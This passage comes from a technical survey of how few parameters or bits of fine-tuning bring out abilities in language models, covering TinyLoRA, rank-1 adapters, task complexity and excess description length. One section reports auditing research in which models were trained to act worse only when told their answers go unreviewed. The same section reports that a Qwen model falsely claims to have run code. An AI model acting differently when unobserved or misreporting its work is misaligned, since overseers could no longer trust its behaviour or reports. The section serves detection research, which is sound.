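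A logistic curve fits the relation between the number of parameters and the share of the gap recovered. For example, a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The curve rises smoothly, with no step where elicitation stops and teaching begins, so a tester who wants a cut-off has to choose one.

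Donoway and colleagues explain the low counts with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode how to reach knowledge the model already has. They claim only that the relation between parameter count and performance might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. A high score with few trained parameters fits their picture, but a test of the distinction would also need tasks that the base model could not do and evidence that learning them took more parameters.

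### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning gives a separate reason to expect small updates. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company, starts from how much a training run can tell the model. An episode is one attempt at a problem together with its reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the family to which GRPO belongs, the update from one episode is

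G = A · ∇ log p(τ),

where τ is the text of the attempt and p(τ) the probability that the model gave it. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes this attempt more likely. The advantage A is the reward minus the average reward of other attempts at the same problem, and it determines whether the weights move in that direction or away from it, and how far.

Anyone with the model and the attempt can compute the gradient without knowing whether the answer was right. Only A depends on the reward. The information that the update carries about the reward function R therefore cannot exceed the information in A:

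I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A) ≤ log₂ B,

where H is entropy, a measure of information in bits, and B is the number of values that A can take, after rounding. For a reward that is simply right or wrong, this comes to about one bit per episode, whatever the size of the model. Supervised fine-tuning supplies information with every token of the written answer. At a typical loss of about one bit per token, an answer of 500 tokens could supply up to 500 bits, although much of that would concern wording and have no bearing on the task.

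Thinking Machines Lab applied this to its own training on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 3 million parameters, which is enough to store all of that information even at the two bits per parameter that earlier researchers measured. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for longer, on 5.3 million attempts, and the lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

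The experiments confirmed the expectation about rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter and for full training. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within the noise of the runs. The company chose Llama over Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves mathematics, which would make it harder to see what reinforcement learning added. It then repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems. Training progressed almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full training, and in every case the model began to write longer solutions, backtrack and check its own work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the findings,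 reports a similar result for a 3-billion-weight model. Over 500 steps, the average training reward with a rank-1 adapter followed the curve for full training.

Supervised fine-tuning gave different results. Thinking Machines Lab compared ranks from 1 to 512 on two large collections of written answers. Every adapter learned as fast as full training at first, but the low-rank ones fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank, as expected if they were running out of capacity. The adapter's placement also mattered. An adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention matrices alone did worse than one with 240 million on the MLP layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a model's weights.

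This is good evidence that rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics. It is weaker evidence of elicitation than it looks, because the rewards limited the run, not the rank. The rewards supply at most 320,000 bits, whether the run trains a rank-1 adapter or all 8 billion weights. If a small amount of incoming information is a sign of elicitation, full training shows that sign too, and the success of rank 1 adds little. The amount is also not negligible, since 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, or about 40,000 characters of plain text.

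The argument has a further consequence that does bear on elicitation. Thinking Machines Lab notes that one bit is a maximum and that a model which never earns a reward learns nothing. Between these extremes, a model that succeeds with probability p gets at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits from each attempt. At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, and at p = 0.001 it is 0.011 bits. At the second rate, the 320,000 attempts would supply only about 3,650 bits in total until the success rate rose. Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong rewards therefore supplies most information about tasks that the model can already do some of the time. The article limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, since other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract much more from an episode, for example by training the model to predict what it observes.

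### TinyLoRA

If rewards supply so little, an adapter of 3 million numbers is far larger than necessary. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tried to find how small an adapter could be. Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank 1, and a rank-1 adapter's size depends on the model's width. Their method, TinyLoRA, removes that dependence by taking the adapter's directions from the frozen weights.

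Any weight matrix W has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. TinyLoRA keeps the r strongest pieces. Their output directions form the columns of U, their input directions the columns of V, and their strengths the diagonal of Σ. The new weights are

W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ,

where each P is a small r × r matrix of random numbers that stays fixed, and training adjusts only the u numbers in v. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 in their main experiments, because larger values made the results worse. The adapter then measures how far the input lines up with the two directions to which W already responds most strongly, mixes those two measurements, and writes the result along the two corresponding output directions. No single matrix gains a direction that it lacked. An earlier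 method, LoRA-XS, has the same form but trains all r² numbers of the middle matrix directly.

One number per matrix still adds up. A language model of the usual design has seven weight matrices in each layer to which a trainer can attach an adapter, so one with 80 layers would need at least 560 numbers. TinyLoRA reduces this by weight tying, in which several matrices share the same v. With n layers, m adapted matrices per layer and n_tie matrices sharing each v, the total is

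n · m · u / n_tie.

If every adapted matrix shares a single v and u is 1, the whole adapter is one number, which still changes each matrix in its own fixed direction.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. Morris and colleagues trained it on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. They tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best, averaged over three runs. After GRPO with 13 trained parameters, the model solved 91% of the test problems, and with 120 it solved 95%. Supervised fine-tuning at the same two sizes gave 83% and 84%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO.

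Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about a thirtieth of what RoBERTa-Large needed to judge paraphrases. Three passes through the problems, with four attempts at each, produce 90,000 rewards. The adapter could hold only a small fraction of the information those rewards could have supplied, so its size was a real limit, unlike in the rank-1 experiments. The rules of arithmetic and the ability to read word problems could not fit into 26 bytes, which makes the case for elicitation stronger here than in those experiments.

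Morris and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning has an advantage because supervised fine-tuning also uses capacity to learn irrelevant details. A written solution contains both the steps that matter and incidental choices of phrasing, and nothing marks which is which. In reinforcement learning, they suggest, features that lead to correct answers go together with reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts. They note that the written solutions did not come from the model being trained, and that the result might change if they did. Prasad and colleagues found large differences in the required adapter size when only the form of the solutions changed, so the disadvantage of supervised fine-tuning may come partly from the solutions rather than the method.

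Larger models needed fewer parameters. In a second experiment, on the hardest problems from MATH, Morris and colleagues report average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, from which one can calculate the gap recovered:

| Model | Untrained | Full training | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 | 392 or 504 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 48.0 | 29% | 80% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 55.2 | 66% | 87% | 95% |
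| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 59.5 | not given | 29% | 70% |

The smaller model had more trainable parameters in each column but still recovered less. Morris and colleagues expect a handful of parameters to be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights. The bottom row complicates the trend, since a model of the same size specialised in mathematics recovered only 29% with 196 parameters, and it had more to gain from full training.

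Model family mattered as much as model size. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-weight Llama model reached 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of the same size reached 74%. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining may explain the gap, and that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

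Morris and colleagues guess that 13 numbers can be enough because the knowledge was already in the model and only the style had to change. A few parameters may be enough to make the model write longer solutions, which earlier work had found to help with mathematics. In the MATH runs, larger adapters tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards. Morris and colleagues did not test the guess separately, for example by asking the untrained model for longer answers, and they caution that all their results concern mathematics.

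### Two baselines for the same model

How much the 13 parameters achieved depends on the untrained model's score, and Morris and colleagues give two. In the text, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts at 76% on GSM8K. In their table of results from the MATH experiment, the same untrained model scores 88.2%. The apparent gain changes a great deal:

| Training | Score | Gain from 76% | Gain from 88.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
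| GRPO, 13 parameters | 91% | +15 | +2.8 |
| GRPO, 120 parameters | 95% | +19 | +6.8 |
| Supervised, 13 parameters | 83% | +7 | −5.2 |
| Supervised, 120 parameters | 84% | +8 | −4.2 |

Training 13 parameters removed more than 60% of the model's errors when measured from the lower baseline, but about a quarter when measured from the higher one. Against the higher baseline, small supervised updates made the model worse, and the four-point gain that Morris and colleagues report for a single parameter would disappear.

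The table gives 76.0% for the untrained 3-billion-weight model, so the figure in the text may be a mistake, but it is at least as likely that the models were tested differently. The table's scores for untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues describe the 3-billion-weight model as reaching 70% after a gain of more than ten points, which puts its starting score below 60%. Both models therefore seem to have started lower in the GSM8K experiments than in the table. If so, the 15 points are a real improvement under those test conditions, but testing the untrained model differently would have produced most of the same gain.

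This problem affects the average over six benchmarks less, because the untrained model had more room to improve on the harder ones. The average still depends on comparing new runs with scores that other researchers obtained, so the percentages of the gap recovered are approximate.

### Searching for a few numbers without gradients

Training so few numbers no longer requires gradients. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, October 2026) replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. The program picks values for the adapter's numbers, has the model attempt 256 problems, and records how many it gets right. A statistical model then estimates the score at untried values, with a margin of uncertainty, and the program uses these estimates to pick the next trial. The study tested ten models from four families,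 mainly with 1 to 8 trained numbers, and used the same adapters, with the same random matrices, for both GRPO and Bayesian optimisation.

This design helps with a weakness of all such counts, which is that a run may fail because the optimiser missed a solution that exists. With up to four trainable parameters, Bayesian optimisation did as well as GRPO or better in most comparisons. On Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, it raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by 5.8, 7.1 and 10.3 points with one, two and four parameters, compared with 4.8, 2.2 and 6.9 points for GRPO. GRPO's gains at these sizes therefore understate what the adapter allows. But Bayesian optimisation had lost its advantage on this model at eight parameters, and it was unreliable at 256.

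The study also measured each model in two ways, and the comparison is more informative about elicitation than the contest between optimisers. A model can draw each token at random according to its probabilities, or it can always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The results on GSM8K for one base model from each family were:

| Base model | Untrained, random draws | Untrained, greedy | Change with four numbers, random draws (GRPO; Bayesian) |
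|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.9% | 88.0% | +6.9; +9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5% | 43.9% | +1.4; +1.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.5% | 22.4% | −0.6; 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 1.5% | 2.7% | −0.5; −0.1 |

Greedy decoding raises Qwen's score by 23 points without any training. No adapter with up to 256 parameters gained as much under random draws, and with up to four parameters, neither optimiser improved the greedy score. On this benchmark, training so few parameters seems mostly to have made the model more consistent in giving the answers that were already most likely. Such a gain is elicitation on almost any definition, and it is less impressive than learning to reason. On the MATH problems, training 256 parameters raised Qwen's score under random draws to about 60%, still below its untrained greedy score of 64%. A rank-32 adapter with 81 million parameters raised the score under random draws to 72%,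 so larger updates added something that greedy decoding could not.

The Llama result shows that a tight limit on adapter size can also fail to elicit an ability the model has. Before fine-tuning, Llama solves 44% of the problems with greedy decoding, so it already has much of the ability. Yet training four parameters raised its score under random sampling by less than two points, whichever optimiser was used. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that for Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, the few directions available to TinyLoRA contain little of use. A small gain under a tight limit is therefore poor evidence that the base model lacked the ability.

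The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gained little at any adapter size, with only 2.9 points on the MATH problems even from the rank-32 adapter. Morris and colleagues found that full training improved the same model by 13.6 points on the same 500 problems. The difference could come from using full training instead of an adapter, or from the limit on answer length during training, which was 3,072 tokens for Morris and colleagues and 1,024 for Kulkarni and colleagues. Still, the disagreement is another reason not to rely much on the size of any single gain.

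### Where the smallest adapters failed

Yin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rank 1. They compared more than a dozen ways of training few parameters with reinforcement learning, mainly on a model of 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had made by training a smaller Qwen model on solutions written by its reasoning model R1. Their overall scores on six mathematics benchmarks were:

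| Method | What it trains | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Nothing | 40.5% |
| Full training | All weights | 44.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | Two thin matrices per weight matrix | 42.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | The same, half as wide | 43.9% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | One column and one row per weight matrix | 40.5% |
| VeRA | Scaling factors around fixed random matrices | 40.7% |
| LayerNorm tuning | The constants that rescale each layer's input | 41.8% |
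| IA³ | Factors that rescale internal signals | 22.3% |

The rank-1 adapter did not change the overall score. (The paper's six benchmark scores average 36.6% for the untrained model, 34.5% for rank 1 and 38.8% for full training. These averages are lower than the paper's overall figures, but they also show no gain from rank 1.) Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum amount of trainable capacity, which they call an expressivity floor, and that the smallest adapters fall below it.

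Capacity alone cannot explain these results. IA³ starts with every factor set to 1, which reproduces the untrained model exactly, so it has the capacity to score 40.5%. Training moved it to settings that scored 22.3%, which is a failure of the optimisation. The parameter counts also suggest that capacity is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues give the size of the rank-1 adapter as 0.0015% of the model, but their figure of 1.55% for rank 32 implies about 0.05% for rank 1, or some 700,000 parameters. Morris and colleagues report success with 13, fewer than one for every 50,000 of those.

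The learning rate is one possible cause. Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method in their main comparison, and the only other rates they tried were lower. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at about ten times the best rate for full training. But Hugging Face matched full training with a rank-1 adapter at the rate Yin and colleagues used, though on a different model, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

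The starting model probably matters more. It had already learned from R1 to write long, careful solutions, and full training added only 4.4 points to its overall score. If TinyLoRA works mainly by changing the style of the answers, as Morris and colleagues guess, it can add little to a model that already has that style. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining improvement requires more parameters or just better training, because the gap is so small and four of the six benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer.

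Yin and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a method that starts the adapter from the strongest directions of each weight matrix. Accuracy fell to 0.2%, which they attribute to a conflict between those directions and the ones that reinforcement learning tends to use. But TinyLoRA confines the whole update to the two strongest directions of each matrix and trains without collapsing, so the explanation cannot hold for every adapter built from those directions.

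### Comparing models under the same limit

A count from one run is hard to interpret on its own because the training procedure affects it so much. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore give a second model, or a second behaviour, the same training under the same limit for comparison. They aim to find behaviours that a model shows only in circumstances an auditor would not think to test. The models could all produce these behaviours, so the test concerns hidden tendencies rather than missing abilities.

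In the first experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One copy, for example, left out warnings about obvious dangers when told this. Five control copies behaved well in all circumstances. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the opening words of the model's reply for it, drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both groups. The researchers then fine-tuned all ten copies on 450 examples of the behaviour without the cue about review, training only a random fraction of the parameters. When that fraction was 5%, each copy with a hidden behaviour took it up more strongly than its control.

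The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately put in the model. Earlier researchers had searched a large number of prompts and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run, but they found no prompt that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, using 5% of an adapter's parameters. The false claims about code reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

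The right fraction of the adapter to use depends on the case. With too few parameters, the models learned nothing, and with all of them, the difference between models largely vanished. It took 15% to 25% of the adapter to tell an emotionally distressed Gemma model apart from two other models. For laziness, defined as completing only part of a list of tasks, the difference was greatest between 10% and 50%. At 5%, even the copy trained to be lazy struggled to learn laziness from the examples, so a tester who used only that fraction could have missed a tendency the model already had.

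## The case for counting bits instead of parameters

A parameter count doesn't measure how much information each parameter holds. Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters would take up twice as many bits at double the precision. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 adapter takes up 48 million bits at 16 bits per parameter, although the rewards in that training run could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. A good prompt can also improve a model's answers without training any parameters. If what fine-tuning adds is information, bits measure it more directly than parameters do, and they allow prompts, training examples and adapters to be compared on one scale.

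### The shortest program that does the task

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which formats to use when responding to people. Supporters pointed out that a thousand examples can teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, that training under 1% of the parameters often works, and that sometimes a prompt is enough. Critics replied that on many tasks scores keep rising with more fine-tuning. Because nobody had defined the terms, it was hard to tell whether the two sides disagreed.

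Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restate the hypothesis in terms of program length. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs, such as school arithmetic problems, and a rule for scoring answers. A program's score is its average over that distribution. The complexity of T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

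C(T at δ) = min { length of P : score of P ≥ δ }.

This program has to contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of the arithmetic problems, it would need enough English to read them as well as the arithmetic. A second quantity lets the program read the weights θ of a language model, without counting them in its length:

C(T at δ given θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }.

The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

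I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ given θ).

It cannot be negative, because a program does not have to use the weights. It also cannot exceed the compressed size of the model by more than a small constant, because a program can always include the whole model.

In these terms, the hypothesis claims that many tasks with a high C(T at δ) have a low C(T at δ given θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how low is low enough or how high δ should be, so they plot the best score against program length instead of setting a cut-off. Including δ in the definition also settles part of the disagreement between the hypothesis's supporters and critics. If a few thousand bits bring a model to 70% on a task but 80% takes far more, the two sides are describing different points on the same curve.

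### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

Each program in the experiments consists of a Python script and a data file. For a prompt, the file holds a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and the script places this text before every question. For a set of training examples, the script fine-tunes the model on them and then uses the fine-tuned model to answer. For an adapter, the file holds the trained weights at 16 bits each, and the script attaches them to the model.

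The program can store text in compressed form and use the language model to decompress it, which takes fewer bits than storing the characters. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gives probability p, so a token takes 1 bit if p is 1/2 and 10 bits if p is 1/1,024. A passage of 100 tokens with probability 1/4 each would take 200 bits, compared with roughly 3,200 for the same text stored as characters. Examples that resemble what the model would have written therefore take few bits.

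Only the length of the finished program counts. The time a researcher spends searching for a good prompt or adapter adds nothing to it, even if the search takes weeks. The program's running time doesn't count either, so a script that fine-tunes the model for ten hours can be as short as one that fine-tunes it for ten seconds.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo3, all of which have published training data and code. They took most of their base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest Olmo3 to 72.2%. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU,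 which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. On the third task, following instructions that a script can check, such as writing only in lower case, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, about 1.25 megabytes.

The same results show what the critics observed. With 4,358 bits, the largest Olmo3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K. With 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much, it reached 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Going further might require a great deal more information.

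Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, sets of training examples at medium lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order depends partly on which adapters the researchers tried. They used ordinary LoRA and a variant that also learns how many bits to use for each weight. Even at rank 1, such adapters have millions of parameters in a large model. The comparison did not include TinyLoRA, whose adapters can be as small as a single parameter and might have appeared among the shortest programs.

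Counting total bits also shows that a compressed fine-tuning update can be much larger than the data used to produce it. In 2024 Liu and colleagues compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about 1 bit per parameter, with little loss of performance, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. For a model the size of SmolLM3, that is 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their whole GSM8K training set at 30 million bits. Anyone with the base model could repeat the fine-tuning from that data, so a description a hundredth as long would produce the same model.

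### Before and after post-training

Post-training is the fine-tuning that developers do after pretraining to make a model follow instructions and reason at length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared the programs that models need before and after post-training, and also tested networks with random weights. No program they tried brought a randomly initialised Olmo3 with 7 billion weights above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. The pretrained version needed programs of 5 million bits to get its best scores in arithmetic and 25 million bits in following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either Olmo3 or SmolLM3.

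The contrast looks largest for SmolLM3, whose pretrained version levelled off on GSM8K only at 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program evidently stores a complete fine-tuned model. The argument about repeating the training applies here too, since a program containing the 30 million bits of training data and the right settings could in principle rebuild those weights at about 1/1,700 of the length. The researchers tried somewhat different learning rates for training sets and for complete models, which may be why the shorter program did not match the longer one's score. The gap between megabytes and kilobytes for Olmo3 is better evidence that post-training shortens the program needed to reach a high score.

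Part of that gap may come from the post-training data. The researchers acknowledge that the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and the instruction test, so a later program had less to add. The result therefore depends on the starting model. A few hundred bytes bring out the ability in the post-trained model, but the pretrained model may need megabytes, some of which may have taught it something. Morris and colleagues likewise added their 26 bytes to a model that its developers had already fine-tuned.

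### Upper bounds and free libraries

Nobody can compute a task's complexity exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general procedure can decide which of those still running will ever finish. Any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the complexity, so, as with d90, a small figure is informative, but a large one might only mean that the researchers missed a shorter program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve their curve by storing a few training examples along with a few numbers that weight the examples' effects on each layer. This did not shorten the programs, and they leave open whether the curve is already close to the true minimum.

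The task's complexity without a model is even harder to estimate, because even a good upper bound would require writing a compact program that solves word problems from scratch. I(T at δ; θ), which would measure how much came from the base model, therefore could not be calculated. This matters for elicitation because a task can also have low complexity because it is easy to describe. Long multiplication, for example, takes only a few lines of code, so a short script could generate a million random products and fine-tune a model that cannot multiply until it can. By this measure the training would add very few bits, even though it would teach the model a new skill.

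Program length also depends on the machine that runs the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose a Python interpreter and treated every Python library as part of the machine. A script can therefore load a language model, attach an adapter and train it in a few lines, and the library code behind those lines counts as zero bits. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by publishing a library that contains the entire solution and then importing it. They did not do this, and the most specialised library they used compresses text with a language model.

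They answer the general worry with a theorem. For any two machines capable of general computation, there is a constant α such that no task's complexity differs between them by more than α bits. This is because either machine can run a program that imitates the other, and α is roughly the length of that program. But α may be large. If the second machine came without the libraries, the imitating program would have to include them, and they are much longer than the programs in these experiments. If a task's complexity is 4,358 bits on one machine and α is several million, its complexity on the other machine could be almost any figure up to several million bits. Comparisons between short programs are also unreliable, because two tasks whose complexities differ by less than 2α could rank in the opposite order on the other machine.

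The better defence of leaving these libraries out is that everyone who adapts a language model already has them, so the count covers only the extra information such a person needs. The remaining scripts are between 2,080 and 8,376 bits long, so at least 2,080 of the 4,358 bits that brought Olmo3 to 72.2% are Python code, and at most 2,278 carry information about arithmetic. For adapters of several megabytes, the script is too short to make a noticeable difference.

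### What the training answers add

A program that stores a training set has to include the questions and answers in full, including details that don't help the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* counts only the answers, then subtracts the part from which the model learned nothing general.

Suppose a sender has n questions with their answers, and a receiver has only the questions. Both have a copy of the base model and have agreed on a training procedure, including the random seed. The sender compresses the first answer using the model's predictions, which takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives that answer probability p. The receiver can decode it because they have the same model. Each then trains their copy on the answer, which keeps the two copies identical, and the sender compresses the second answer with the updated model. Once the receiver has every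 answer, both can make as many more passes through the data as the procedure requires without exchanging more bits.

The whole message takes ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ bits, where ℓᵢ is the loss on answer i just before the model trains on it. This sum is the area under the loss curve during the first pass through the data, which most training software already records.

Not all of those bits end up as useful changes to the model. Answers contain details that even a well-trained model cannot predict, such as a choice between two equally good wordings. The final model's average loss on new examples, L_test, measures how many bits per answer remain unpredictable to it. Subtracting that amount for each of the n answers gives the excess description length:

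EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test.

In the following invented cases, all losses are in bits and each training set has five answers.

| Case | First-pass losses | Sum | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Model B | 4.0, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 8.2 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Model A, lower learning rate | 4.0, 3.8, 3.5, 3.2, 3.0 | 17.5 | 1.0 | 12.5 |
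| Model A, trained for too long | 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5 | 12.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |

Models A and B start and finish at the same loss, so tests before and after fine-tuning could not distinguish them. But B needed little more than the first answer to reach its final level, as expected if it already had the ability and only needed to be shown what the trainer wanted, while A kept learning from each further answer. The paper proposes that, relative to the improvement, elicitation absorbs few bits and teaching absorbs many.

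The last row of the table shows when the measure breaks down. Training on the same five answers too many times can make a model memorise them and predict new ones worse. The paper proves that the expected EDL is at least zero if no training step makes the model worse on new examples on average. Early stopping helps to meet this condition. A negative value is a sign that training made the model's predictions worse.

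An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could achieve, whereas EDL subtracts the final model's loss. The older measure therefore depends less on where training stopped, but nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real task. EDL is never larger than the older measure, and the two agree when training comes close to the optimum.

EDL depends on the training procedure as well as the model and the data. With a lower learning rate, Model A in the table learns more slowly in the first pass but catches up in later ones. Its EDL rises from 7 to 12.5 bits, even though its final test loss is the same. The paper calls this dependence "not a defect but a feature", since procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information from data, and recommends keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. The dependence is useful for comparing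 procedures, but it is more of a problem for judging what a base model could already do, because a poorly chosen learning rate makes elicitation look more like teaching. Task complexity avoids this problem in principle by taking the shortest program over all procedures, although in practice researchers can only try some of them.

### Random labels and surprising answers

The paper uses small hypothetical cases to show what EDL does and does not count. In one of them, the trainer labels every example at random. With ten possible labels, a sensible model gives each a probability of 1/10 and loses 3.32 bits per label. A thousand labels take 3,320 bits to send. Since the model cannot predict random labels for new examples either, its final test loss is still 3.32, and the EDL is 3,320 − 1,000 · 3.32 = 0. Memorising the labels in later passes does not change this, because the first pass records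 each loss before the model has seen the label. (A model that memorises so thoroughly that it becomes overconfident about new examples would have a negative EDL.)

A count of dimensions mixes storage with learning that carries over to new examples, while EDL separates them. Li and colleagues' digit network, for example, needed far more dimensions to fit shuffled labels than true ones, even though fitting the shuffled labels taught it nothing that would help with another image.

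A single example can also teach a learner a lot. Suppose a learner knows that one of 1,024 rules governs a set of yes-or-no questions and considers the rules equally likely, so it has 10 bits of uncertainty. The trainer shows it a question to which exactly one rule gives the answer "yes", and the correct answer is "yes". The learner had given that answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so sending it takes 10 bits, and it leaves only one possible rule. If the rules were evenly split on most other questions, the learner's loss on each of those falls from 1 bit to zero. After ten of them, the total reduction in loss equals the 10 bits needed to send the first answer.

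The paper's account of this case is slightly different and not quite right. It says that such an example adds only log₂ k bits to the EDL, where k is the number of possible labels, while removing log₂ m bits of uncertainty about m rules. For a yes-or-no label and 1,024 rules, that would be 1 bit against 10. But this assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that equally many rules predict each label. Together, these assumptions imply one rule per label, so m equals k and the two amounts are the same. If the rules are unevenly spread across the labels, as in the example above, the surprising label itself takes log₂ m bits to encode.

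The limit of 1 bit for a yes-or-no label still holds, but it applies to the average over the label's possible values. The answer to that question would almost always have been "no", which rules out very little and provides about 0.001 bits, so the label provides only 0.011 bits on average. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the reward for one success by a model that rarely succeeds provides far more information than the reward for its average attempt.

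Elicitation can take few bits because the number of possibilities to choose from can be small. A base model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4" or say that this is a simple addition problem. It can produce either, and one example shows which kind of reply the trainer wants. If there were eight equally likely kinds of reply, choosing one would take 3 bits, however much arithmetic that reply then requires.

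Teaching a set of unrelated facts has a different pattern. Suppose that a task covers K facts, that each example concerns one of them at random, and that knowing a fact saves Δ bits whenever it comes up. With u = n/K, the expected value after n examples is about

EDL ≈ K · Δ · [1 − (1 + u)e^(−u)].

For K = 100, the average per example is 0.05Δ after 10 examples, 0.30Δ after 179, and 0.10Δ after 1,000. It starts low because the model has seen only a few of the facts and still does badly on the rest, so the final test loss is nearly as high as the first-pass losses. It peaks when the model has seen about 83% of the facts, then falls because most examples repeat facts the model has already learned. According to the paper, the average should fall from the start when training only elicits an ability. A tester can therefore look at how the average changes with the number of examples, not just at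 a single total. A companion paper runs this test on real models.

The paper also describes two ways real data can distort the pattern. First, a rule that saves 5 bits but applies to only 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by 0.05 bits, so a model could learn something important about rare inputs while barely changing the EDL for the whole distribution. Second, fine-tuning often teaches an answer format along with the ability, such as beginning with "The answer is". A model learns the format within a few examples, which produces an early burst of easily learned bits. The paper recommends counting the loss only on the part of the text that contains the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

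These deliberately simple cases assume separate facts and ideal learners. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning and has no direct counterpart yet for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the answers and there is no list of correct ones to transmit.

### A guarantee for new problems

Work on reinforcement learning has instead measured the size of the finished adapter and used it to bound the accuracy on problems the model has never seen. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extend the argument about lucky models that Aghajanyan and colleagues had used for subspaces. There are at most 2^C different adapters with a description of C bits. For any one of them, the chance that its accuracy on m random problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). The chance that this happens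 to any of the 2^C adapters is therefore at most 2^C · e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to a small probability ε and solving for t gives

t = √( (C · ln 2 + ln(1/ε)) / 2m ).

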